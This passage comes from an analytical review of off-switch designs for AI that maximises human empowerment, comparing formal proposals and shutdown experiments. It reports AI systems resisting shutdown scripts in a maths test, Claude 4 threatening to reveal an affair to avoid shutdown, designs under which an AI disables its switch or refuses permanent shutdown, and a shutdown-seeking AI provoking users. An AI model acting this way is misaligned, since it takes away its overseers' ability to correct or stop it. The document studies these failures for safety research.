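The hedge therefore works mainly through $d$, and only where the AI can find a practical alternative to itself. It does not help when $d$ is large because the designer listed many trivial variations, such as different ways of folding napkins.

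### Planning for corruption

Heitzig and Potham's other hedge is to have the AI plan for the possibility that it becomes permanently corrupted and starts minimising human power. This gives the AI a new reason to keep an off-switch, because its owner may need protection from it if that happens.

The additive model can include this risk. Let $\kappa$ be the chance of corruption per step, and suppose that a corrupted AI leaves its owner with $\lambda$ bits less than they would have with no AI. The owner presses the destroy button with probability $q$ per step while the AI is healthy and $s$ once it is corrupted. With no self-term, the AI keeps the button if

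$$b(1-\gamma)+\gamma\kappa\theta\lambda>\gamma q\,\bigl[(1-\varphi)\,d-\varphi\lambda\bigr]$$

$$\theta=\frac{\gamma s}{1-\gamma+\gamma s},\qquad \varphi=\frac{\gamma\kappa}{1-\gamma+\gamma\kappa}$$

Here $\theta$ is the share of the harm from corruption that the switch prevents, and $\varphi$ is the share of the discounted future that an AI without a switch would spend corrupted. The new term on the left is the switch's protective value. The right-hand side shrinks because destroying a healthy AI also spares the owner the harm it could do if it became corrupted.

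Suppose the owner has 8 bits with a healthy robot, 3 without it and 0 with a corrupted one, so $d=5$ and $\lambda=3$. With $b=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $s=10\%$, the highest $q$ is:

| Assumed chance of corruption per step | A corrupted AI can't disable the switch | A corrupted AI disables it at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 0.1% | 0.30% | 0.24% |
| 1% | 3.7% | 0.99% |
| 2% | no limit | no limit |

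In the last row, the AI would rather be destroyed than keep running without a working switch.

The hedge can also reverse the effect of patience. With the hedge and a 0.1% chance of corruption, raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the limit in the middle column from 0.30% to 0.40%. Without the hedge, the same change lowers the limit from 0.20% to 0.02%. A more patient AI loses more if it is destroyed, but it also gives more weight to the long period its owner might spend under a corrupted AI.

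A corrupted AI would not obey the switch if it could avoid it, because by assumption it minimises human power and a working switch gives the owner power. In Heitzig and Potham's button model the human moves first at each step, so the owner might get one chance to press the button before the AI disabled it. The switch fully protects the owner only if the AI can't reach it, for example because it cuts the electricity from another building. An AI with this hedge therefore has a reason to put the switch out of its own reach while it is still healthy.

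The hedge doesn't help if the AI is already faulty. The AI models itself as healthy now and possibly corrupted later, so it treats a press today as a press on a healthy AI. The robot with an undetected fault would still raise only its estimate of $q$ in response to a press.

Heitzig and Potham's proposed calculation also needs a correction. They reverse the sign of human power in corrupted states, then reverse the sign of the long-term score when a healthy AI looks ahead to those states. The two reversals would cancel in a plain sum, but their long-term score is the negative logarithm of a sum over time. At $\gamma=0.99$, with $\xi=\eta=1$ and a long future, an owner with 5 bits of power at every step gets a score of −1.6 if the AI stays healthy and 11.6 if it is corrupted. The AI would favour corruption unless it reduced the owner's power by more than 13 bits. Designers could avoid this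 by predicting the corrupted AI's behaviour from the reversed objective and scoring the results with the original one.

### Human power as a constraint

An AI could also pursue some other aim, such as its current user's wishes, while treating human power as a limit on what it may do. Heitzig and Potham give one version, in which an action in state $s$ is permissible if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-2^{-L(s')}\bigr]\ \ge\ \frac{-2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma}$$

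$P$ is present human power, $L$ is long-term human power and $s'$ is the next state. The right-hand side is the value of a future in which human power stays at its present level. In the additive model, the rule requires average human power after the action to be at least as high as present power.

Suppose the owner has 8 bits of power while the robot is running, plus 1 bit if the pause button works, and loses 5 bits during a pause. The owner pauses the robot 10% of the time. The owner's present power is 9 bits. Average later power is 8 bits if the robot disables the button and 8.5 bits if it leaves the button alone, so the rule forbids both. Heitzig and Potham warn that constraints on long-term power may be impossible to satisfy, and in this example any expected use of the switch makes the constraint impossible to satisfy.

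Designers would then need a fallback rule. If the AI chose the smallest violation, it would keep the pause button in this example. But if asked to shut down permanently, it would refuse, because the human would have 3 bits of empowerment if it obeyed and 8 if it refused.

The constraint can also be too loose. If the robot found a way to add 2 bits to its owner's power, keeping the button would give 10.5 bits and disabling it would give 10. The constraint would permit both, so a robot whose task was to clean without interruption could disable the button. A different version, which only forbids actions that lower $L$, lets the AI disable the switch exactly when doing so raises long-term human power, so the outcome depends on the original condition again. A limit on total power protects the switch reliably only if a separate limit covers the switch itself.

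### Compensating the AI for a press

Utility indifference, an older proposal described in *Human Control*, gives the AI a reward when someone tells it to shut down. The reward makes up for whatever the AI loses, so the AI has no reason to seek or avoid the instruction. In the additive model, this cancels the whole right-hand side of the destroy condition. Keeping the button is then worth $(y+b+re)/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than disabling it is worth whenever $b$ is positive.

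The human term fills a gap in this proposal. *Human Control* points out that a utility-indifferent agent may have no incentive to preserve equipment it uses only for shutdown, and that it may build other agents that ignore shutdown. With a human term, the AI loses $b$ at every step if it lets the switch decay. But the compensation also removes the AI's reason to protect $x$. If the compensation covers any loss, the AI can let its owner become someone who is helpless without the AI.

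*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) applies a related approach to almost any goal. The AI predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without giving anything up, and then pursues that prediction short-sightedly. Preventing a change can't improve a score that already assumes the change won't happen. Applied to the off-switch, this would set $q$ to zero when the AI scores its actions, so $b$ would again determine the result. $x$ would also lose the weight that possible shutdown gives it.

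### Ranking the switch above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the switch its own place in the objective, above the AI's task. The objective has five parts, in order of weight:

| Part | Score in each round |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for the human's approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down |
| Switch access | Minus the change in the chance that the switch works, compared with doing nothing |
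| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of other measures, compared with doing nothing |
| Task | Usefulness, between $-B$ and $B$ |

The AI maximises a weighted sum, but the gaps between the weights keep a lower part from overriding a higher one. Calling the weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$, the theorem requires

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\alpha_5$$

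where $c_{\min}$ is a negative number that sets how small an impact penalty can be. With $B=1$ and $c_{\min}=-0.5$, weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three. An AI that acts without approval then loses 20 points for deference and can gain at most 19 from truthfulness, low impact and the task together. If the owner's dependence enters only through the task score, it can never be worth more than 2 points, however large $d$ is.

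According to the theorem, every optimal policy in a single round of the off-switch game waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. Within those limits, it does the task as well as possible. The result doesn't depend on what the human and the AI each know or on how rational the human is. But Nayebi proves that an AI can meet these requirements and still do harm on average, and rules this out only by adding assumptions about the human's judgement and the effects of shutdown.

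The extension to many rounds is much weaker. It requires each safety margin, calculated from the weights, to exceed the largest possible change in later rewards. No choice of weights meets this requirement unless $\gamma$ is below 1/11. Even then, the bound on the probability of failure grows more than elevenfold with each extra round. The extended version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* suggests widening the gaps between weights as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but the largest possible change in later rewards grows along with the weights.

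This limit on the proof also affects the AI's incentives. With the weights above, the AI earns 10 points for deference in every round in which it waits for approval. Suppose it earns none once it is off. At $\gamma=0.99$, it would lose 990 points if it were shut down permanently from the next round, but only a single penalty of at most about 35 if it disabled the switch. It could then keep earning points by asking for approval from a human who can no longer stop it. Later rounds would bring no further penalty because the score compares each action with doing nothing in that round. The AI would therefore have a reason to stay on so that it could keep deferring. Designers could fix this by awarding the same points in every round after a shutdown that the human ordered.

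Nayebi calls the design the first complete formal solution in the off-switch game. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had already constructed agents that satisfy the same five requirements for a corrigible agent, which Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The paper also describes an agent that satisfies all five but is still less corrigible than people would like. None of these designs still works if an attacker rewrites the objective. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an altered agent will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

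### Shutdown instructability

*Human Control* starts from how the AI and the human should behave, and leaves open what the AI maximises. Let $H=0$ mean that the human asks for shutdown, $S=0$ that the AI and any agents it has created shut down, and $U$ the outcome's value to the human, with zero as a neutral level. An AI is "shutdown instructable" if it meets the three conditions mentioned earlier:

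- **Obedience:** $P(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1$, even in situations where the AI expects that nobody would ask.
- **Vigilance:** the AI ensures with probability 1 that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect a better result from it.
- **Caution:** $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]\ge0$.

Together these guarantee that the AI does no harm on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks the AI to stop and it does, so the expected outcome is at least as good as shutdown. Caution ensures that the expected value of shutdown is at least zero.

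*Human Control* also proves that obedience and vigilance are equivalent to a form of human control. Under this form of control, a human whose values changed would still do at least as well as by shutting the AI down, provided that the change didn't make them less vigilant. An AI that works out what people want and shuts itself down at the right times may not give them this control. In the paper's example, a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. The result suits the user, but the same chatbot would fail a user who simply wanted it to obey.

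Caution addresses $d$ by limiting how badly off people are without the AI, not how much the AI helps. If the neutral level is the 5 bits the owner had before the robot arrived, the robot may raise $y$ to 8 as long as $x$ stays at 5. If $x$ then falls to 3, as in the dependence loop, the robot is no longer cautious, even if it would still obey.

Designers could apply the three conditions as constraints on any objective, including one based on human power. The destroy condition would then no longer matter, because the AI could not choose to disable the switch. But vigilance and caution both refer to what is good for the human, and an AI that knew exactly what that was would have much less need for instructions. *Human Control* suggests approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits and penalties for large or irreversible effects, but says some of these methods will probably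 not guarantee vigilance. The definition also permits some manipulation. For example, an AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant human would still want it to continue.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) keeps the idea of empowering a human but narrows it to the power of a designated person or group, the principal, to understand, guide and correct the AI. Help on the stairs has no value in itself, so it adds nothing to $d$. In the additive model with no self-term, $d=0$ means the AI keeps its switch no matter how often the principal presses it.

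A shutdown order still poses a problem, because nobody can correct an AI that no longer exists. In one of Potham and Harms's examples, the AI notices that it can't help the principal to correct it while it is off, but it treats quick shutdown as part of the principal's power and obeys without protest. A similar argument applies to ordinary orders. Whether the AI draws a cat doesn't affect the principal's ability to correct it, but ignoring a request to draw one would take away some of the principal's control.

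The AI may still ask a question before it stops. In another example, it is painting a car when the order comes, and it asks whether it should put the paint away first, which the principal decides.

An AI that defers unconditionally will also obey harmful orders. In Potham and Harms's example, a principal orders the AI to kill a burglar. The AI warns the principal and suggests disabling the intruder instead, but obeys when the principal insists. As safeguards, they propose certifying principals, auditing how they use the AI, and setting technical limits on some harmful actions regardless of the principal's orders. Those limits are exceptions to deference, so someone would have to make sure that none of them covered the off-switch. Their paper is a research agenda and contains no results. Potham also co-authored the objective under which a robot usually prevents its own destruction. That objective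 is meant to produce corrigibility as a by-product of human power.

### Shutdown as a goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) reverse the incentive by making shutdown the AI's only final goal. People get useful work from the AI by keeping barriers in front of the switch until the work is done. The barriers also serve as tripwires. For example, if designers fear that the AI could learn to hack, they can lock the switch behind a code that only a hacker could break, so that an AI that learns to hack will turn itself off.

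Conitzer makes shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The inner one is weak enough for any dangerously capable AI to escape, and the switch is just outside it. The outer one is as strong as possible. An informal proof shows that people would never create a dangerous AI this way, but it relies on strong assumptions. It holds only if every dangerous set of abilities includes a lesser set that is enough to reach the switch, and if developers test an AI that can reach the switch before they build a dangerous one. That AI must also press the switch immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones.

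In the additive model, this approach corresponds to a bonus of $g$ bits for every step after shutdown. The condition becomes

$$b(1-\gamma)>\gamma q\,(d+re-g)$$

If the bonus $g$ is at least $d+re$, the AI keeps the switch however often people press it, but if $g$ is more than $d+re+b$, the AI does better to press the switch itself. With $d=5$, $b=1$ and no self-term, only a bonus between 5 and 6 bits makes the AI keep the switch without pressing it, whatever the probability that people press it. A bonus of 5.5 would lead the AI to destroy itself once its owner had learned to cook and $d$ had fallen to 3. Goldstein and Robinson, like Conitzer, want a shutdown goal with a value well above this range, and rely on barriers to keep the AI from reaching the switch too soon.

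If an AI with a shutdown goal can't reach the switch, it may try to make people press it. Goldstein and Robinson consider one that is supposed to draw cute animals but produces disturbing pictures so that its users will turn it off. They reply that people would learn from this failure and try again with a better setup. For example, a slow shutdown could first cut the AI's computing power until it couldn't keep misbehaving. This reply is reasonable when the AI draws disturbing pictures, but less so when its first provocation could kill someone. They also concede that the AI might resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal.

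Conitzer raises a problem that matters especially when $d$ is large. People may come to depend, perhaps for their survival, on an AI that has never managed to reach its switch, and then one day it succeeds. A human term would normally discourage this, but here the bonus is designed to outweigh that term.

### An indispensable AI ordered to shut down permanently

Suppose an AI runs a hospital's ventilators and no staff or machines can take over today. The director orders its permanent shutdown. The designs lead to quite different behaviour:

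| Design | Before the order | When the order comes |
|---|---|---|
| Human term, no self-term | Disables the switch unless an order is very unlikely | Refuses if it can |
| Failure hedge | Prepares a backup if it can afford one | Refuses if it can and still expects a large loss |
| Corruption hedge | May put the switch out of its own reach | Can't refuse if it has done so |
| Limit on human power | May find no permissible action | Depends on the fallback rule |
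| Ranked objective, single round | Leaves the switch working | Stops, whatever happens to the patients |
| Shutdown instructability | Must keep the hospital able to cope without it | Stops, but has already failed the caution condition |
| Corrigibility as the only goal | Points out the danger to the director | May ask about a handover, then obeys |
| Shutdown as the goal | Looks for a way to shut down | Stops at once, if it hasn't already |

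One argument for an unconditional switch is that the AI's own estimates may be wrong. A faulty AI may believe that it is indispensable, and the director may have ordered the shutdown because of that fault. If the AI may refuse whenever $d$ is large enough, the same error that makes it dangerous also lets it continue. The exception would also reward an AI for becoming indispensable. *Human Control* argues for strict obedience because any lapse, even in an unlikely situation, leaves some possible world in which people suffer from failing to control the AI. It is also easier for inspectors to test whether an AI stops than to test whether it would refuse only for good reasons.

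The case for exceptions is that the patients would die, and that the director may have made a mistake or be acting under threat. *Human Control* notes that switching off an AI in charge of an electricity network could be dangerous, and that shutdown should ideally return control to people responsibly. It also accepts that designers must limit a user's control when the user makes harmful requests.

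As in the stairs example, the danger justifies delaying the shutdown but not refusing it permanently. Designers could build a fixed handover time into the switch and have a timer outside the AI's control cut the power when that time runs out.

A delay also gives a corrupted AI time to do damage. If one such order in ten follows corruption, the delay is worthwhile as long as the harm it prevents with a healthy AI is more than a ninth of the harm a corrupted AI could do in the same time. If nine in ten follow corruption, the harm prevented must be more than nine times the harm a corrupted AI could do. With a backup ready, the hospital could use a switch that works immediately.

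## What has been tested

No published experiment seems to have given an AI that maximises human power an off-switch it could disable. The support for the button model comes from equations that Heitzig and Potham solved numerically for different probabilities of the button being pressed. They leave empirical tests to a companion paper. Existing experiments each cover part of the problem.

### Helping one person

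The grid world with the key and the door is the closest test, because its robot pursued the same kind of objective as the robot in the button model. Heitzig and Potham treated every open cell as a possible goal for the human. The human wanted to reach one particular cell, but the robot didn't know which. In training, the robot first learned a model of how the human would pursue each goal, assuming that the human expects the worst from it. It then learned its own policy by trial and error. All five runs, each with a different random seed, ended with the door open and the human's way clear.

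The robot had no self-term and no off-switch. An open door would keep helping the human even if the robot were off, so the robot never had to weigh preserving an off-switch against providing help that would stop whenever the human pressed it. Five successes in one small layout show little about other layouts, and Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether the second phase of training always converges.

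The Empower method of Ellis and colleagues has been tested with 18 people. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was a model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

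Fourteen participants (78%) preferred Empower, saying they would enjoy using it more. The reported p-value of 0.015 is the chance of at least 14 such answers if everyone had chosen by coin toss. Also counting equally lopsided results against Empower would raise it to 0.03. A smaller majority, 61%, found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, a relative increase of 31%. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long. In a plain-language summary, Ellis and colleagues suggest that people like an assistant that does the easy parts and leaves them the interesting work.

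Participants could reject any suggestion, and the assistant couldn't stop them, but it wasn't trained to preserve that freedom. It learned only to reproduce predictable code, so it never compared a future in which it stays on with one in which it doesn't. The training objective also had no term for the assistant's own empowerment, and Ellis and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that an assistant trained to empower itself would become a general power-seeker. The study doesn't estimate $d$, the loss from the AI's absence. The unassisted session came first, and the published comparisons are only between assistants.

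### Helping one person at another's expense

Earlier empowerment assistants, such as the 2020 lunar-lander copilot, mostly served one simulated person or one player. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues added a bystander. In their five-by-five grids, a user and a bystander walk to goals that reappear elsewhere once reached, while an assistant moves boxes to help the user. Yang and colleagues measured the bystander's empowerment over three steps and compared it with the level when the assistant acted at random.

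They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. In each layout, they trained one assistant to raise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The bystander lost empowerment in these shares of the layouts:

| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
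| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the empowerment assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there.

The freezing ability lets the AI pause a person. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant used it because the bystander's movements got in the way of the user's goal. The empowerment assistant had less reason to use it, since it already expected the bystander to move at random. They describe the empowerment assistant's rate as dropping from 31% to 27%, but with 100 layouts in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

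These assistants had no self-term and no off-switch, but a bystander whose path the assistant blocks would have good reason to want a switch. A switch the bystander holds has a value $b$ of zero to an assistant that counts only the user's power, so the assistant would disable the switch if it helped the user at all and expected any chance that the bystander would press it.

Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that adds the two people's empowerment with equal weights. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals. The new objective would also give the bystander's off switch a positive value, but that value would have to outweigh the user's loss.

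### A self-term in a larger world

The game characters described earlier had a self-term, but they played in small levels and looked only a few moves ahead. Ji, Lin and colleagues (*Scaling Empowered Agents*, 2026) trained agents to maximise only their own empowerment in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters.

Exact channel capacity is impractical to compute in such a game, so Ji and colleagues estimated it from skills, which are distinct ways of behaving that the agent learns. A classifier predicts from the results which skill the agent used. More reliable predictions indicate that the agent has more influence from its starting point. A second policy then steers the agent towards states with high estimates. This policy maximises a discounted sum of future empowerment, whereas the older agents moved to the best next state. The long-run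 loss of empowerment from permanent shutdown therefore affects this policy much more directly.

Ji and colleagues' agents unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per attempt, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without outside rewards. They also learned to dodge and kill zombies and to build shelters. The researchers counted only control over the agent's inventory, so health had no value in itself. The agents learned to survive because a dead agent can't change its inventory. A switched-off agent can't change its inventory either, so the same training would reward avoiding an off-switch. But the game contained no human and no switch, and the examples of survival behaviour come from individual runs.

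### Language models and shutdown

Tests on language models have included a shutdown mechanism that the AI could get around, but no explicit empowerment objective. Thorstad describes the largest, a maths test by Schlatter and colleagues. Each of the 13 models learned that its next request for a problem would trigger the shutdown script, and it counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

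Instructions changed these rates a great deal. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt said that shutdown came before the current task, and 2% of the time when it said that shutdown came before every other instruction.

One explanation is that the models were trying to finish their task. They had been told to solve the problems, and Thorstad points out that nothing suggested shutdown would do more than interrupt that work. Another possible explanation, supported by the Google DeepMind test described earlier, is that the instructions were ambiguous. But ambiguity doesn't easily explain why Grok 4 so often resisted after the clarification.

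Self-preservation is a third explanation. In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in 2025, Claude 4 read fictional emails about a supervisor who planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. But in the Google DeepMind test, the prospect of a more capable replacement ended the resistance, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation. A useful further test would be to shut the models down after the last problem, when a model that resists only to finish its task would have no reason to resist.

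Thorstad adds that the maths test was a single task involving no serious harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. All the models named here date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

These results are only indirect evidence about an AI with an explicit empowerment objective. Nobody knows how much weight, if any, a language model gives to its own influence or a person's. In the maths test, nobody depended on the model's answers, so $d$ was roughly zero, and disabling the script didn't lower anyone's measured power. The models also responded strongly to wording, whereas an AI that calculates human power would respond only to changes in its estimates.

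The tests would matter more if engineers built a human-power objective into a language model, since the model might keep habits from its earlier training. Researchers could check whether it does by starting with a model that resists shutdown and running the maths test on it before and after Empower training.

### A direct test

A direct test could extend the grid world with the door. A simulated home would have 32 rooms of four cells each, with doors that only the robot can open and that close behind the owner. The owner could reach 128 cells while the robot is running and four while it is off, so $d$ would be 5 bits. If the doors stayed open, $d$ would be 0. The owner would carry a remote control that stops the robot, but the robot could cover its own receiver beforehand to disable the remote. The remote would pause the robot in half the runs and destroy it in the other half. The simulation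 would have to continue after the robot is destroyed, so that the objective counts the power the owner still has.

Each errand also needs a deadline shorter than a typical pause. Without one, a pause would hardly lower goal-based power, because the owner could restart the robot and finish the errand slightly later. With $\gamma_h=0.99$ and $\zeta=2$, a one-step delay lowers it by 0.03 bits instead of 5. Heitzig and Potham assume in their button model that the owner has less power during a pause. Runs without deadlines would show whether the full measure makes the pause button safer than their model predicts.

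The experimenters would test six press probabilities and three values each of the self-weight, the horizon and $d$. With two kinds of button, that makes 324 combinations, or 1,620 runs with five random seeds for each. Yang and colleagues trained assistants on 400 layouts under two objectives, so a study of this size looks feasible in such a small world.

The table shows how the additive conditions predict the highest press probability that the robot tolerates will change if the switch adds a full bit and the robot has 3 bits of empowerment. Unless noted, $\gamma=0.99$ and there is no self-term. For the pause button, the probability is the share of time the robot is off.

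| Change | Button | Predicted limit |
|---|---|---|
| $r$ from 0 to 0.4, with $d=0$ | Destroy | From no limit to 0.84% |
| $r$ from 0 to 0.4, with $d=5$ | Destroy | From 0.20% to 0.16% |
| $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.999, with $d=5$ | Destroy | From 2.2% to 0.02% |
| $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.999, with $d=5$ | Pause | From 22% to 20% |
| $d$ from 2 to 5 | Pause | From 51% to 20% |

According to the first two rows, the effect of a self-term should be obvious when the owner can manage without the robot and almost invisible when they can't. The next two rows test whether a long horizon endangers only the permanent switch.

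For each combination, the experimenters would record how often the remote still works when the owner uses it. The observed limit is the press probability at which the remote starts to fail in more than half of those uses. They should first calculate the best policy exactly, which is possible in a small world, and then train robots by trial and error. Comparing the two would help them tell a mistake in the theory from a failure of training. A second remote that does nothing would show how often the robot covers a receiver by accident.

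The experiment could also test how much the switch is worth. With a remote, the owner can be in any of the 128 cells with the robot on or off, so the switch adds one bit. If the only switch is on the wall of one room, the owner can combine "off" with only the four cells of that room, so the switch adds 0.044 bits. At $d=5$, replacing the remote with the wall switch lowers the predicted limit for pausing from 20% to 0.9%. Heitzig and Potham's curved scoring, with power in bits, gives a limit of 3.3% for the remote, so testing the remote with a pause probability of 10% would distinguish their scoring from the additive model.

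A last set of runs could test the undetected fault by making the trained robot lock doors the owner could otherwise open. The button model predicts the robot will cover its receiver once the presses exceed its limit, while a robot that treats presses as evidence about $d$ should leave it uncovered.
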